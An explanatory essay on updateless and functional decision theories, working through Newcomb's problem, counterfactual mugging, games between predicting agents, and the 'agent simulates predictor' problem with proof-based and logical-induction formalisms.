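# Can updateless decision theories settle bargaining, blackmail and games between agents that predict each other?

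## Newcomb's problem, updateless theories and what a clean solution would be

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Updateless decision theories are a family of proposals developed since 2009, mostly on the discussion forum LessWrong and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. They share the idea that an agent should act on the plan it would have chosen before it learned its situation. When a single agent faces a passive world or a reliable predictor, this idea gives clear answers, and agents that follow them tend to end up richer. When several capable agents bargain, threaten, simulate and commit against one another, it is much less clear that the idea gives any answer, and the people who came up with it were among the first to say so.

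### Newcomb's problem

Most of this work descends from a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). An agent may take two boxes, A and B, or only box B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. Before the agent chooses, a predictor whose forecasts the agent trusts almost completely predicts the choice. It puts the million in box B if it expects the agent to take only that box, and otherwise leaves box B empty. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, set the predictor's accuracy at 99%.

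An agent following evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act that would be the best news about how things turn out. If the agent takes one box, the million is 99% likely to be there, so the expected sum is $990,000. If it takes both, the million is only 1% likely to be there, and the expected sum is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000, or $11,000. The agent takes one box because that is the better news.

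Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent picks the act with the best causal effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot affect. The agent's choice cannot change the contents of box B. If p is the probability that box B is full, taking only box B has an expected value of p × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever p is. The CDT agent therefore takes both. The predictor usually foresees this and leaves box B empty, so the agent usually gets $1,000.

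Causal decision theorists usually reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. They argue that a predictor could also pay people for choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet, and that this would not make alphabetical choice rational. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that Newcomb's predictor responds only to what the agent decides, not to how it decides, so any agent can get the million by predictably taking one box.

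EDT has a problem of its own. Suppose a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. An EDT agent gives up a pleasure worth $1,000 because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion, even though abstaining does nothing to prevent cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares want one rule that takes one box and also smokes. To show that the two cases differ, they imagine offering a CDT agent two binding contracts in advance, one to take a single box and one never to smoke. The agent signs the first, because signing causes the predictor to fill the box, and turns down the second.

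### Choosing before looking

A second puzzle brings out a fault that CDT and EDT share. Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, imagined a trustworthy predictor, by convention called Omega, that tosses a fair coin. In the version used from here on, Omega asks the agent for $100 if the coin lands heads. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $1,000, provided that it predicts the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. The coin lands heads. Omega explains all this, truthfully, and asks for the money. (Nesov's prize was $10,000 and his coin was the other way up, which made the deal worth $4,950.)

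Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $1,000 = $450, and being an agent that refuses is worth nothing. After the toss, paying costs $100 and gains nothing. An EDT agent would promise in advance to pay if it could, but if it hadn't promised, it would refuse when asked. The same is true of a CDT agent, except that, as the LessWrong reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory* points out, it would want to promise only if it got the chance before Omega examined it, because a later promise can't cause the prediction. The entry calls this conflict between earlier and later preferences dynamic inconsistency.

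An updateless agent pays. It knows that the coin landed heads, but it still weighs plans by its prior, the probabilities it held before the observation. By that measure, the plan "pay on heads" beats the plan "refuse on heads" by $450.

Readers of Nesov's post found this hard to accept. One protested that the coin had already fallen, that he was on the losing side, and that there would be no second round. Another replied that anyone who wants to be the sort of person who does X when Y happens had better do X when Y happens. Defenders still argue roughly this way. Another objection has held up better than the first. It involves an anti-Omega, who pays $1,000 to exactly those agents who would have refused Omega. If the agent expects to meet the anti-Omega with probability p and Omega otherwise, a paying policy is worth $450 × (1 − p) and a refusing policy $1,000 × p. One commenter calculated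 that paying is the better policy only while p is below 9/29, or about 31%. This matters little without a reason to believe in an anti-Omega, but it shows that the updateless verdict depends on the prior, including the probabilities it assigns to beings the agent never meets.

### UDT 1.0, UDT 1.1 and FDT

Wei Dai gave the first general statement of updateless decision theory (UDT) in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai treated the agent as a program S that receives a string X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and returns a string Y. The world is another program that calls S, or several such programs if the agent is unsure which world it inhabits. To choose Y, the agent works out how each world program would run if S returned Y on input X, and picks the output whose results it likes best. The agent never applies Bayes' rule explicitly. World programs that do not depend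 on its answer to X contribute the same amount whatever it answers, so they do not affect the choice and the agent does not have to declare them impossible. In counterfactual mugging, both outcomes of the coin flip affect the choice, because the heads branch calls S directly and the tails branch contains Omega's prediction of S.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, put this into symbols. Let E range over the possible histories of the world programs, U(E) be the agent's utility, and M(X, Y, E) be the probability that history E results if the agent returns Y on input X. UDT 1.0 returns the Y that maximises

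EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E), summed over all E.

The hard part is M, which Dai called a mathematical intuition and left open. The agent's output is a mathematical fact about its code, and M must assign sensible probabilities to what would follow from outputs the code will never produce. That requires a theory of logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about facts that follow from what an agent already knows but that it has not yet computed.

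Dai soon found a bug. Omega copies an agent, tells one copy "1" and the other "2", and asks each to choose A or B. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they match. The copy told "1" considers what choosing A would imply about the other copy. If it implies that the other copy also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that the other chooses B, and both options look worthless. If it implies that the other copy chooses B, both options look equally good, and the agent breaks the tie, say towards A. The other copy reasons the same way and also chooses A, so they get nothing. UDT 1.1 fixes this by having the agent set its input aside and choose a policy f, a plan that gives an action for each thing it might observe. The agent finds the f that maximises Σ M(f, E) × U(E), and only then looks up f(X). Of the four possible policies, "A if 1, B if 2" and its mirror image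 both win, and both copies break the tie between them the same way, so each gets $10.

Functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed at MIRI, reaches similar verdicts but derives them differently. The agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. The formal version uses Judea Pearl's *do* operator, from the mathematics of causation. A CDT agent uses *do* to set its physical act and recomputes only the effects of that act, whereas an FDT agent uses it to set the output of a mathematical function and recomputes everything that depends on that output, including the predictor's forecast.

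| Theory | What the agent maximises, having observed x | Newcomb's problem | Counterfactual mugging, after heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | expected utility given x and *do*(act = a) | two boxes | refuses |
| EDT | expected utility given x and act = a | one box | refuses |
| UDT 1.0 | prior expected utility if the program returns a on x | one box | pays |
| UDT 1.1 | prior expected utility of a whole policy f, then plays f(x) | one box | pays |
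| FDT | expected utility given *do*(decision function returns a on x) | one box | pays |

In the FDT row, the observation x only determines which output the agent sets. FDT counts as updateless because the agent does not condition its beliefs about the world on x. The published equation compares single actions, as UDT 1.0 does, though Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version that compares policies. FDT also differs in style from Dai's UDT, which conditions on the agent's output roughly as EDT would, while FDT performs CDT-style surgery on a graph.

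That graph is FDT's weak point. It has to show how changing the output of one function would change everything else, but Yudkowsky and Soares take it as given. They call the question of how to construct it perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz also objected that the theory rests on an impossible supposition (that a fixed function returns something other than what it does return) without explaining how to compute what follows. UDT has the same gap, which it labels M.

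### Two games

Predictors are unusual opponents because they have no interests of their own. The Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken are enough to show what changes when the other party does have interests. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player cooperates or defects. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each swerves or goes straight.

| Outcome | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
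| Both cooperate / both swerve | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Only the first player defects / goes straight | 5, 0 | 5, −1 |
| Only the second player defects / goes straight | 0, 5 | −1, 5 |
| Both defect / both go straight | 1, 1 | −100, −100 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the only equilibrium is mutual defection, since each player scores higher by defecting whatever the other does. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no change could make one player better off without making another worse off. Mutual defection is not Pareto-efficient, because mutual cooperation would give both players 3 instead of 1.

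Chicken has the opposite problem, because it has too many equilibria. In one, the first driver goes straight and the second swerves. In another, the roles are reversed. In a third, each driver goes straight with probability 5/104, just under 5%, which leaves the other indifferent between going straight and swerving. Predicting which equilibrium the players will reach is the problem of equilibrium selection, and here each player prefers a different one. Both swerving is not an equilibrium, though it looks like a fair compromise. It is also inefficient if the drivers can toss a shared coin, since letting the coin decide who goes straight gives each of them a higher average payoff, (5 − 1)/2 = 2.

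Updateless agents handle both games well when the opponent is an exact copy. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe a CDT agent that meets its identical twin in a Prisoner's Dilemma and defects, since its act cannot cause the twin's act. An updateless agent treats only two outcomes as possible, 3 each or 1 each, and cooperates. Cooperation can still be the better choice when the copy is imperfect. If the opponent makes the same choice with probability q, then with the payoffs above cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth q + 5(1 − q), so cooperating is better when q is above 5/7.

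Chicken between copies requires UDT 1.1 rather than UDT 1.0. Suppose the game labels the copies 1 and 2, and the agent's prior gives it an even chance of either label. The policy "straight if 1, swerve if 2" is then worth 2, compared with 0 for always swerving. The reverse policy is also worth 2, but the copies run the same program, so they break the tie the same way. Two drivers with different code have no such guarantee, and each would break the tie in its own favour.

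### Where the updateless rule is enough

Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer who has worked on UDT since its early days, noticed that UDT's good results among copies don't depend on the players being copies. His *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* considers games in which all players have the same utility function. If everyone plays their part in the joint policy with the highest expected utility, no player can gain by deviating, because no other joint policy is better for anyone. So "everyone uses UDT" is a Nash equilibrium, and it gives every player the highest expected utility possible in the game, even if the players don't share code. The argument does require them to agree on the relevant probabilities as well as on the utilities, and to have a common way to break ties if several joint policies are equally good.

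Single-player games are the simplest case. With perfect memory, the result is ordinary expected-utility maximisation. A player with imperfect memory behaves at different moments like a team of players who want the same thing. An example is the absent-minded driver, who must turn off at the second of two identical exits but cannot remember whether he has passed the first.

The result is a little weaker than it looks. In Slepnev's example of a common-interest game, Alice and Bob are in separate rooms with two buttons each. If both press button 1, they win $100 each. If both press button 2, they win $200 each. If they press different buttons, they get nothing. The updateless choice is to press 2, but if Bob has settled on button 1, Alice gets nothing by pressing 2 and would win $100 by pressing 1. When a reader raised this kind of objection, Slepnev accepted a weaker reading, on which a player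 is justified in assuming that the others use UDT, and admitted that his own view of the idea kept changing.

Slepnev and a commenter also disagreed about what UDT 1.1 contributes. The commenter thought choosing a policy was a way of selecting an equilibrium, while Slepnev thought it made more equilibria reachable. He illustrated this with a second game, in which an experimenter tells Alice and Bob which button to press, and both win $500 if both obey and $100 if only one does. A UDT 1.0 agent that reasons by strict proof looks for a theorem of the form "if everyone told to press 1 complies, the payoff is such-and-such". It finds none, because the payoff also depends on what people given a different instruction do. On either view, the players' common interests determine which equilibrium is selected, since one is best for everybody.

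With different utility functions the proof fails at its first step, because no single joint policy has the highest expected utility for every player. In the Prisoner's Dilemma each player most prefers to defect while the other cooperates, and Chicken has the same kind of conflict. One could maximise the sum of the two utilities, but an agent's preferences do not fix the scale of its utility function. Multiplying one player's utilities by ten leaves that player's preferences unchanged but can change which policy maximises the sum, so the weight given to each player has to come from outside the decision theory.

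Slepnev extends the result to games in which some group of players can jointly secure the best outcome for each of its members. This covers the stag hunt, where two hunters do best by hunting the stag together but each can safely catch a hare alone. It does not cover the Prisoner's Dilemma, which he regards as a good sign. Nobody has a motive to cheat in a game of pure common interest, but cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma requires knowing the other player's mind in enough detail to rule out cheating. He thinks game theory will never reduce to decision theory, and that the best we can do for now is draw the border between them accurately.

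### Two lists of open problems

The people closest to UDT saw early that most of its problems lay beyond that border. In 2010 Slepnev listed five that were unsolved. One was a population puzzle, in which a lone CDT agent among cooperative updateless agents does better than they do. In another, an agent with far more computing power than its predictor simulates the predictor and concludes that it should take both boxes. He called a third the stupid winner paradox. Two superintelligences dividing $10 can presumably settle on $5 each, yet a human can demand $9 from a superintelligence that foresees the demand and accepts the remaining $1. The fifth was the general case of agents with partly conflicting goals who know each other's source code, for instance in a Prisoner's Dilemma with unequal payoffs.

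The remaining problem, fourth on his list, is purely logical. Action A pays $5 and action B pays $10, and either pays another $1 if anyone ever proves that the standard axioms of arithmetic are inconsistent. B is obviously better, but no program that is sure to halt can compute the total payoff, so an agent that must calculate exact utilities before comparing them gets stuck. Vladimir Nesov thought the answer was straightforward, because the agent can prove that A pays $5 or $6 and B pays $10 or $11, which is enough to choose B. Slepnev had asked for a mechanical procedure that leads to the answer, and another commenter questioned whether Nesov's comparison would work with less convenient ranges, such as $5 or $11 against $10 or $15. When the ranges overlap like this, the agent needs probabilities for unproved mathematical statements, so it again needs M.

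Thirteen years later Dai judged that the other four were definitely still open. By then he had listed seven problems of his own in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (Dai 2023). He suggests there that MIRI may have been wrong to present FDT as a clear advance, and that more philosophers might have been interested if FDT had been presented as evidence that decision theory is stranger than anyone had thought. Two of the problems concern the self. UDT has no obvious place for a preference about what happens to *me*, as opposed to the world at large, and it turns questions about how to reason from one's own existence into questions of preference, without explaining where those preferences come from. Two more concern foundations: how to define "what would follow if my program returned something else", and how humans, who cannot read their own source code, should reason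 about such things.

The other three problems involve other agents. One is the population puzzle again. Another is the commitment race, in which each agent gains by binding itself before it learns what the other has done. Dai says this race extends even to the order in which agents think about one another. The last is that game theory among updateless agents is more confusing than anything CDT agents have to deal with. As far as Dai knew, nobody had definitively solved any of the seven problems, and "most are wide open".

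Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of learning agents, objected to that phrase in the comments. She thought the problems reduce to questions within her own research programme, and that progress there supports the intuition behind UDT even if every early formalisation was wrong. She soon granted that the problems were open. Dai said he would not lower his estimate that UDT was a wrong turn by much, because he had seen too many promising approaches run into new difficulties.

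### Tests for a clean solution

Much of this disagreement comes from people wanting different things from a solution. Here, a clean solution is one that gives a definite verdict in every game, does well against copies and other opponents, and does not rest on an arbitrary choice of prior or fairness norm. The definition also includes two other common requirements, that an agent following the rule should want to keep following it and that a real machine should be able to run it, at least approximately.

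Definiteness rules out "play some Nash equilibrium", which in Chicken permits either driver to go straight. Philosophers dispute the performance test, although it sounds like the least controversial one. Schwarz considers a Newcomb problem in which both boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million. He agrees that nearly all those who take one box end up rich, but still holds that taking both is rational, because anyone actually facing the boxes gets $1,000 more that way. Yudkowsky and Soares think a theory of rationality has gone wrong somewhere if one would hide it from one's children for their own good. In games with several agents, performance also depends on the opponents. Kosoy points out that two copies of an ideal theory would have to get a symmetrical result in Chicken, such as the average of 2 from the shared coin, whereas a rock with "straight" written on it gets 5 against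 any sane driver.

Yudkowsky and Soares also expect a correct theory to "endorse its own use". CDT fails this test because a CDT agent that foresees Newcomb-like problems would rewrite itself to follow some other rule, which they count in favour of FDT. But Dai uses the population puzzle to raise a difficulty. A CDT agent surrounded by updateless agents has good reason to stay as it is, and if it doesn't want to convert, it is hard to see on what basis updatelessness is an advance for that agent.

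The literature has two standards for computability. Soares and Fallenstein want an idealised procedure first, even though nobody could run it, because people who cannot define the best decision in theory are probably not ready to approximate it in practice. UDT 1.1 is clearly such a procedure. An agent with n possible observations and k possible actions has k^n policies to compare, and needs the unexplained M for each of them. Slepnev used to tell people that UDT was unusable in real life because it required proofs about other people's minds, and part of the appeal of his common-interest result was that it avoids such proofs. The objection still holds when interests conflict. Limits on computation then become part of the game, because what an agent can work out about its opponent affects how the opponent should treat it.

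That leaves arbitrary inputs, where Dai and Kosoy disagree most clearly. Kosoy thinks a subjective prior is unavoidable, because any agent does better in the worlds its prior favours and no prior is best in all of them. Dai would find it "pretty unsatisfying" if the choice of prior turned out to be arbitrary. Kosoy's position seems acceptable for a single agent facing nature, and decision theorists have long accepted it. It is harder to accept when the prior is about other players. In Chicken, a driver who thinks the other has a 4% chance of going straight does best to go straight, but at 6% he does best to swerve. If both drivers start from 4% and neither updates, they both go straight and crash.

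## An agent that can simulate its predictor

In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor understands the agent much better than the agent understands the predictor. Gary Drescher, a computer scientist who writes on decision theory, asked what happens in the reverse case. His predictor can't run the agent's program from start to finish, but it can reason about the program in general terms, much as a person can foresee that a chess engine will beat him without foreseeing its moves. The agent has enough computing power to simulate the predictor exactly.

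The agent runs the simulation and learns what is in box B before it chooses. Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whatever is in box B, so the agent takes both. Even a weak predictor can foresee this, so it leaves box B empty and the agent gets $1,000. A slower agent that couldn't run the simulation would have taken only box B and got $1 million.

Being updateless doesn't protect this agent, because it worked out the prediction by reasoning. An updateless agent ignores its observations when it picks a policy, but Dai's definition of UDT doesn't tell it to ignore the results of its own reasoning. Standard decision theory doesn't help either. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) points out that the dominant theories of rational choice assume an agent can perform every relevant computation, which means the agent is never uncertain about the prediction.

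### Choosing by proof

It is easier to see where the reasoning goes wrong if we study an agent whose reasoning we can write down in full. Slepnev described one in *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, before he published a formal version of Drescher's problem in May 2011. The agent has the source code of the world and of itself. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I do a, I get at least u", and takes the action with the highest u it has proved. This is proof-based UDT. Provability replaces M, the unexplained judgement about what would follow from each output.

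In ordinary logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false. So if the agent will take both boxes, the statement "if I take one box, I get nothing" is true, even if box B would have been full had the agent taken only that box. An agent that found a proof of this statement first would take both boxes, which would make the statement true.

Slepnev and Nesov found a way round this, which Slepnev published as *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). Their agent can ask an oracle whether a given statement has a proof in some formal system S, such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. It then does the following:

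1. If S proves that the agent will not take some action a, take a immediately.
2. Otherwise, for each action a, find a payoff u such that S proves "if the agent takes a, the payoff is u". If some action has no such proof, give up.
3. Take the action with the highest u.

Slepnev calls step 1 "playing chicken with the universe" (it has nothing to do with the game of Chicken). It ensures that S can never prove that the agent will avoid an action, as long as S proves only true statements. In Newcomb's problem, the world program calls the agent's own code twice, once to fill the boxes and once to make the choice. S can therefore prove from that program that taking one box pays $1,000,000 and taking two pays $1,000. If S also proved that taking one box pays $42, both results could hold only if the agent doesn't take one box, so S would prove that it doesn't. Step 1 would then make the agent take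 one box, and S would have proved something false. So the misleading proof doesn't exist, and the agent takes one box.

All this relies on the predictor being a copy of the agent's program. In the discussion of the post, where Nesov and Slepnev were working out how to write up the results, one comment conceded that there was no good account of problems that were "even slightly 'unfair'". Its two examples were Drescher's problem and a Prisoner's Dilemma between players who aren't symmetrical.

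### Stronger axioms against more computing power

A weak predictor needs some other advantage to predict a strong agent. In the formal models, that advantage is better axioms. ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, can prove that everything Peano arithmetic (PA) proves is true, which PA can't prove about itself. So the predictor can have ZFC but only a limited length of proof, while the agent has PA and no limit.

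The agent in these models looks for a proof that some action pays $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and takes the first action for which it finds a proof. If it finds none, it takes both boxes. Omega looks for a proof of what the agent will do, and fills box B only if it proves that the agent takes one box.

Suppose first that the agent searches ZFC proofs up to length N, and Omega searches PA proofs without limit. The key lemma is that ZFC has a short proof of this equivalence: the agent takes one box if and only if PA proves that it does. If the agent takes one box, PA can prove it, because the agent stops after a bounded number of steps and a PA proof can list them all. If PA proves that the agent takes one box, then it does, because PA is sound, and ZFC proves that PA is sound.

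The agent can therefore prove that Omega's prediction will match its choice, and that it will get $1,000,000 if it takes one box. It won't find a proof that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000. If it did, it would take both, Omega would predict this, and the agent would get only $1,000, so ZFC would have proved a falsehood. So the agent takes one box, which Omega has filled.

In the reversed setup, Omega searches for ZFC proofs up to length N, and the agent searches for PA proofs with no limit. The lemma now applies to Omega, so ZFC proves that Omega predicts one box if and only if PA proves that Omega predicts one box. The agent can trace Omega's whole run, so it can prove what box B contains. If box B is full, the agent finds a proof that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000, which is the first thing it looks for. If box B is empty, the best payoff it can prove is $1,000, again from taking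 both. ZFC can carry out this argument within length N, so Omega proves that the agent takes both boxes, and Omega therefore leaves box B empty.

| | Agent trusts predictor | Agent simulates predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Agent searches | ZFC proofs up to length N | all PA proofs |
| Omega searches | all PA proofs | ZFC proofs up to length N |
| What the lemma ties to provability in PA | the agent's choice | Omega's prediction |
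| Agent takes | one box | both boxes |
| Payoff | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

The losing agent has a proof that taking one box pays nothing, and no proof that it pays a million. One could defend its choice as distrust of the predictor. PA can't prove that ZFC is consistent, so the agent has no grounds for trusting a prediction made with ZFC, and perhaps taking both boxes is right against a predictor one has no reason to trust. But distrust alone would leave the agent unsure what one box pays, not give it a proof that the payoff is zero.

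The result doesn't depend on the length limit either. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, suggested a version with no limits. It replaces PA with PA+Π1, which is PA plus every true statement of the form "for every number n, φ(n)", where a program can check φ for any particular n. No program can list all these axioms, so whoever uses them needs an oracle one level above an ordinary halting oracle. The other party has the ordinary oracle and ZFC. The agent's choice depends only on which proofs exist, and "no proof of X exists" is a statement of the same form as the added axioms. For any combination ψ of such statements, ZFC proves that ψ holds if and only if PA+Π1 proves ψ. This equivalence plays the role of the earlier lemma, and both verdicts stay the same.

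A modest advantage in axioms is not always enough to predict such an agent. Call PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent PA+1, add the axiom that PA+1 is consistent to get PA+2, and so on. Modal UDT is proof-based UDT written in provability logic, the logic of statements about what a system can prove, and its "escalating" form uses the next system up for each new proof search. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* gives small counterexamples to both halves of the conjecture that a predictor using, say, PA+100 would always predict an agent that makes fewer than 100 searches, and that the agent would always pick the best action given a correct prediction.

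In one game, action 2 always pays 5, and action 1 pays 10 if the predictor proves that the agent will take action 2, and otherwise 0. The agent can't find a proof that action 1 pays 10, because it would then take action 1 and make the predictor's theorem false. So it takes action 2. But PA+100 can't prove that it will. If PA+100 were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so the agent would be able to prove that action 1 pays 10 and would take action 1. To rule this out, PA+100 would have to prove its own consistency, which it can't do, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

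The other example swaps the 10 and the 0, so that action 1 gives 10 unless the predictor proves that the agent will take action 2. A program that always takes action 1, without any reasoning, gets 10. To get 10, escalating modal UDT would need to prove that PA+100 won't prove a falsehood about it. The system it is using can't prove this, so it takes action 2 and gets 5, even though the predictor is right about the agent in this example.

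### Choosing a policy after a little thought

Nesov's early proposal for Drescher's problem was to stop the agent from knowing the prediction. The agent takes both boxes if it proves, within some number of steps, that the predictor expects it to take one. A sound predictor that expects one-boxing only when it can prove the agent will one-box can't be wrong, so the agent should never find a proof of that prediction. But such a proof exists whenever the predictor expects one-boxing, because simulating the predictor amounts to a proof. Its length is proportional to the predictor's running time, so an agent that searches every proof up to that length will find it.

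It works better for the agent to decide before it runs the simulation. Abram Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) develops this idea using logical induction, a method developed at MIRI for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. A logical inductor works like a betting market in which simple programs trade in statements, and the price of a statement serves as its probability. The prices improve over time as more proofs are found. A market qualifies as a logical inductor if no efficient trader can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a bounded amount.

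Write P_n for the market's prices after n steps. Demski's agent first stops at a much earlier step, f(n), which could be log n, and chooses the policy p that maximises

E_f(n)[ utility, given that the agent's policy is p ].

A policy is a program that takes the later prices P_n and returns an action. The agent then continues running the market to step n and takes the action the policy returns. Occasionally it picks a policy at random instead, so that it keeps learning the value of policies it would otherwise avoid.

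If the predictor has the prices from some step g(n), earlier than n but well after f(n), it has time to work out which policy the agent chose. The agent had not yet worked out the prediction when it chose, so it treated taking one box as evidence that box B was full. It therefore takes one box and gets the million. If the predictor fills the box whenever it thinks the chance of one-boxing is at least 95%, the agent takes one box just over 95% of the time and averages almost $50 more than the million.

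An agent using the same method also pays up in a counterfactual mugging where the "coin" is a hard mathematical question, as long as the market can't answer the question by step f(n). Demski still calls the method "a dirty trick", because the theory doesn't specify which f to use. If f grows too fast, the agent already knows the prediction when it chooses its policy and takes both boxes, but if f grows too slowly, it chooses knowing almost nothing. With a base-2 logarithm, for example, an agent that thinks for a million steps chooses its policy after about 20, and one that thinks for a billion steps chooses after only about 30.

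The agent picks its policy using its beliefs after 20 steps, which are prices in the logical inductor's market. Demski's later essay, *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), says that logical induction gives "essentially no guarantees" about beliefs this early. The condition that defines a logical inductor only rules out unlimited profits over an infinite run. A trader that starts with most of the money can keep a false statement's price near 1 until it has lost that money, and the condition sets no limit on how long this takes. One could replace the first thousand sets of prices with arbitrary numbers and the market would still qualify as a logical inductor.

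The agent could in principle choose the policy "think for longer, then decide". But it would have to recognise that its early beliefs are poor and know when further thought would spoil its position. Those judgments are also beliefs, and are no more guaranteed to be right than the others. UDT needs an early state that already gives sensible weight to everything later thought might reveal, and Demski reports that nobody has found one.

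Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, suggested adding a stage in which the agent uses the prices at f(f(n)) to decide how to use the prices at f(n), and so on up. Martín Soto, who had tried something similar, replied that this only moves the problem, because adding stages better protects the agent against learning too much but makes it depend more on the silly opinions it held at the earliest stage. Soto thinks no general solution is possible, because anyone who knew which information to ignore would either have done the thinking already or have been lucky in their prior. His argument looks sound against any fully general solution, but some f may still work well enough on the problems real agents meet. Demski prefers to look at which facts people intuitively want to be updateless about.

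Policy selection fails one of Demski's test cases whatever f is. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge and 5 for staying put, but a troll blows up the bridge, leaving the agent with 0, if and only if the agent crosses as one of its random experiments. If the agent could prove that crossing yields 0, it would cross only as an experiment, so the troll would blow up the bridge and crossing would yield 0. By Löb's theorem, if a system proves that a statement would be true if it were provable, the system proves the statement. So the agent proves that crossing yields 0 and stays put, although it could have crossed safely. With a slower f, the agent still finds the proof, only later. Demski hadn't checked the argument in detail, and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted it.

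### Agents that learn to take one box

Asymptotic decision theory also uses a logical inductor, and is meant to avoid the choice of f. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* (Diffractor, 2018) describes an agent with a list of models of its situation, each of which takes a strategy and returns a payoff. The agent discards any model that gets its actual payoffs wrong. From the rest, it picks the model whose best strategy returns the highest payoff, and plays that strategy.

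In Drescher's problem, the true model puts the strategy "always take one box" in the agent's place everywhere, including inside the predictor's reasoning, and returns a payoff of $1 million. The agent learns to use this model and takes one box. A simpler agent learns from its own random experiments, which the predictor is too weak to foresee. In these experiments, two boxes pay $1,000 more than one, so the agent drifts towards taking both and loses the million.

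The theory works only with a finite list of models. Suppose an infinite list contained, for every n, a model in which a button gives n electric shocks and then rewards the agent forever. An agent that always trusts the most hopeful surviving model would press the button forever. An agent that follows the theory also refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging. One of the theory's inventors suggested fixing this by choosing a strategy with little computing power and running it with a lot, but admitted that there is no canonical way to decide how much less to use for the choice, which is the same problem as choosing f.

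The original proof that the agent does at least as well as every strategy on its list was also wrong. If an agent must match the move of a copy, "always left" and "always right" both succeed every time. The agent rates them equally, mixes them evenly, and matches its copy only half the time. It is less clear how the agent does in Chicken. Researchers had set the theory aside because they thought two such agents would crash. Diffractor found a mistake in that argument, but also gave an example in which the agent can't predict which model it will use and sometimes crashes when playing against itself.

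Vanessa Kosoy takes a different approach, in which the agent learns to stay predictable. The approach is part of her work on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses describe only part of the world. The agent plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly. Each round, the predictor looks at the agent's current state and tries to simulate it, and succeeds unless the agent runs a program that takes too much computation for the predictor to simulate. If the simulation fails, box B may stay empty. The agent can then learn the rule "if I run no such programs and take only box B, it will be full". No other hypothesis guarantees as high a payoff, so the agent learns to follow this rule and not to simulate the predictor, though it has the computing power to do so.

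This is the most appealing of the repairs, because the agent finds out for itself when thinking is harmful. But the part of the agent that always runs has to be simple enough for the predictor to follow, and Kosoy accepts that some cutoff is needed for what counts as a predictor. The agent also needs many rounds, so Demski asked about an agent that faces its last predictor or cares little about later rounds. Kosoy replied that an agent that cares so little about the future should take both boxes. Demski thought this missed the point, because if both sides can think before the first round, an agent that predictably takes one box gets more in that round. He suggested that the agent could practise on smaller problems in its head and learn to commit early, though he granted that it might learn this too late.

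### Is the problem fair?

Perhaps no decision theory should have to solve this problem. Chris Leong's *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* (2019) starts from Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor responds only to what the agent decides, not to how it decides. Drescher's predictor seems to fail that test because it can follow only reasoning below a certain complexity, so two agents could both take one box and get different amounts. Slepnev agreed that the problem doesn't seem fair in spirit. He had defined three essentially equivalent classes of fair problem for UDT (single-player games, programs with a halting oracle, and formulas of provability logic), and this problem fits none of them.

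Kosoy once made the complaint more sharply by joking about a "predictor" that is a single line of code. The code always defects, with a comment that it does so only because it knows you will. If a predictor can be arbitrarily weak, at some point it isn't predicting anything, and an agent is foolish to try to please it.

In the formal models, though, Omega makes no mistake. It proves that the agent will take both boxes, so it leaves the opaque box empty. A program that took one box would get the million however much computing power it had. Another reply to Leong made a similar point about learning. If the predictor is a logical inductor and the agent keeps to one policy through a long series of these problems, the predictor will eventually learn that policy, whatever the agent's source code looks like, and then only the policy matters.

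Dai answered that a problem is fair if it captures some aspect of a real one, and that this one captures something about bargaining. He believed that Drescher had distilled it from a game in which a human and an AI that can simulate him each write down a demand. Dai had, as far as he knew, been the first to devise that game. Leong replied that life can be unfair, and that being too clever sometimes gives others a reason to act against you. If so, it hardly matters whether the problem is fair. Opponents will treat an agent differently depending on whether they can follow its reasoning, and users of a theory that ignores this will lose money.

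In a discussion of Demski's essay, one commenter proposed a proof-based UDT agent for Chicken that swerves unless it can prove that its opponent will swerve. Another asked what a human should do against such an agent if it had vastly more computing power and could simulate him. The human should go straight, because the agent will prove that he does and swerve, so he gets 5 and it gets −1. The first commenter conceded the point and noted that the human's advantage again comes from stronger axioms, since he assumes that PA is consistent, which the agent can't prove.

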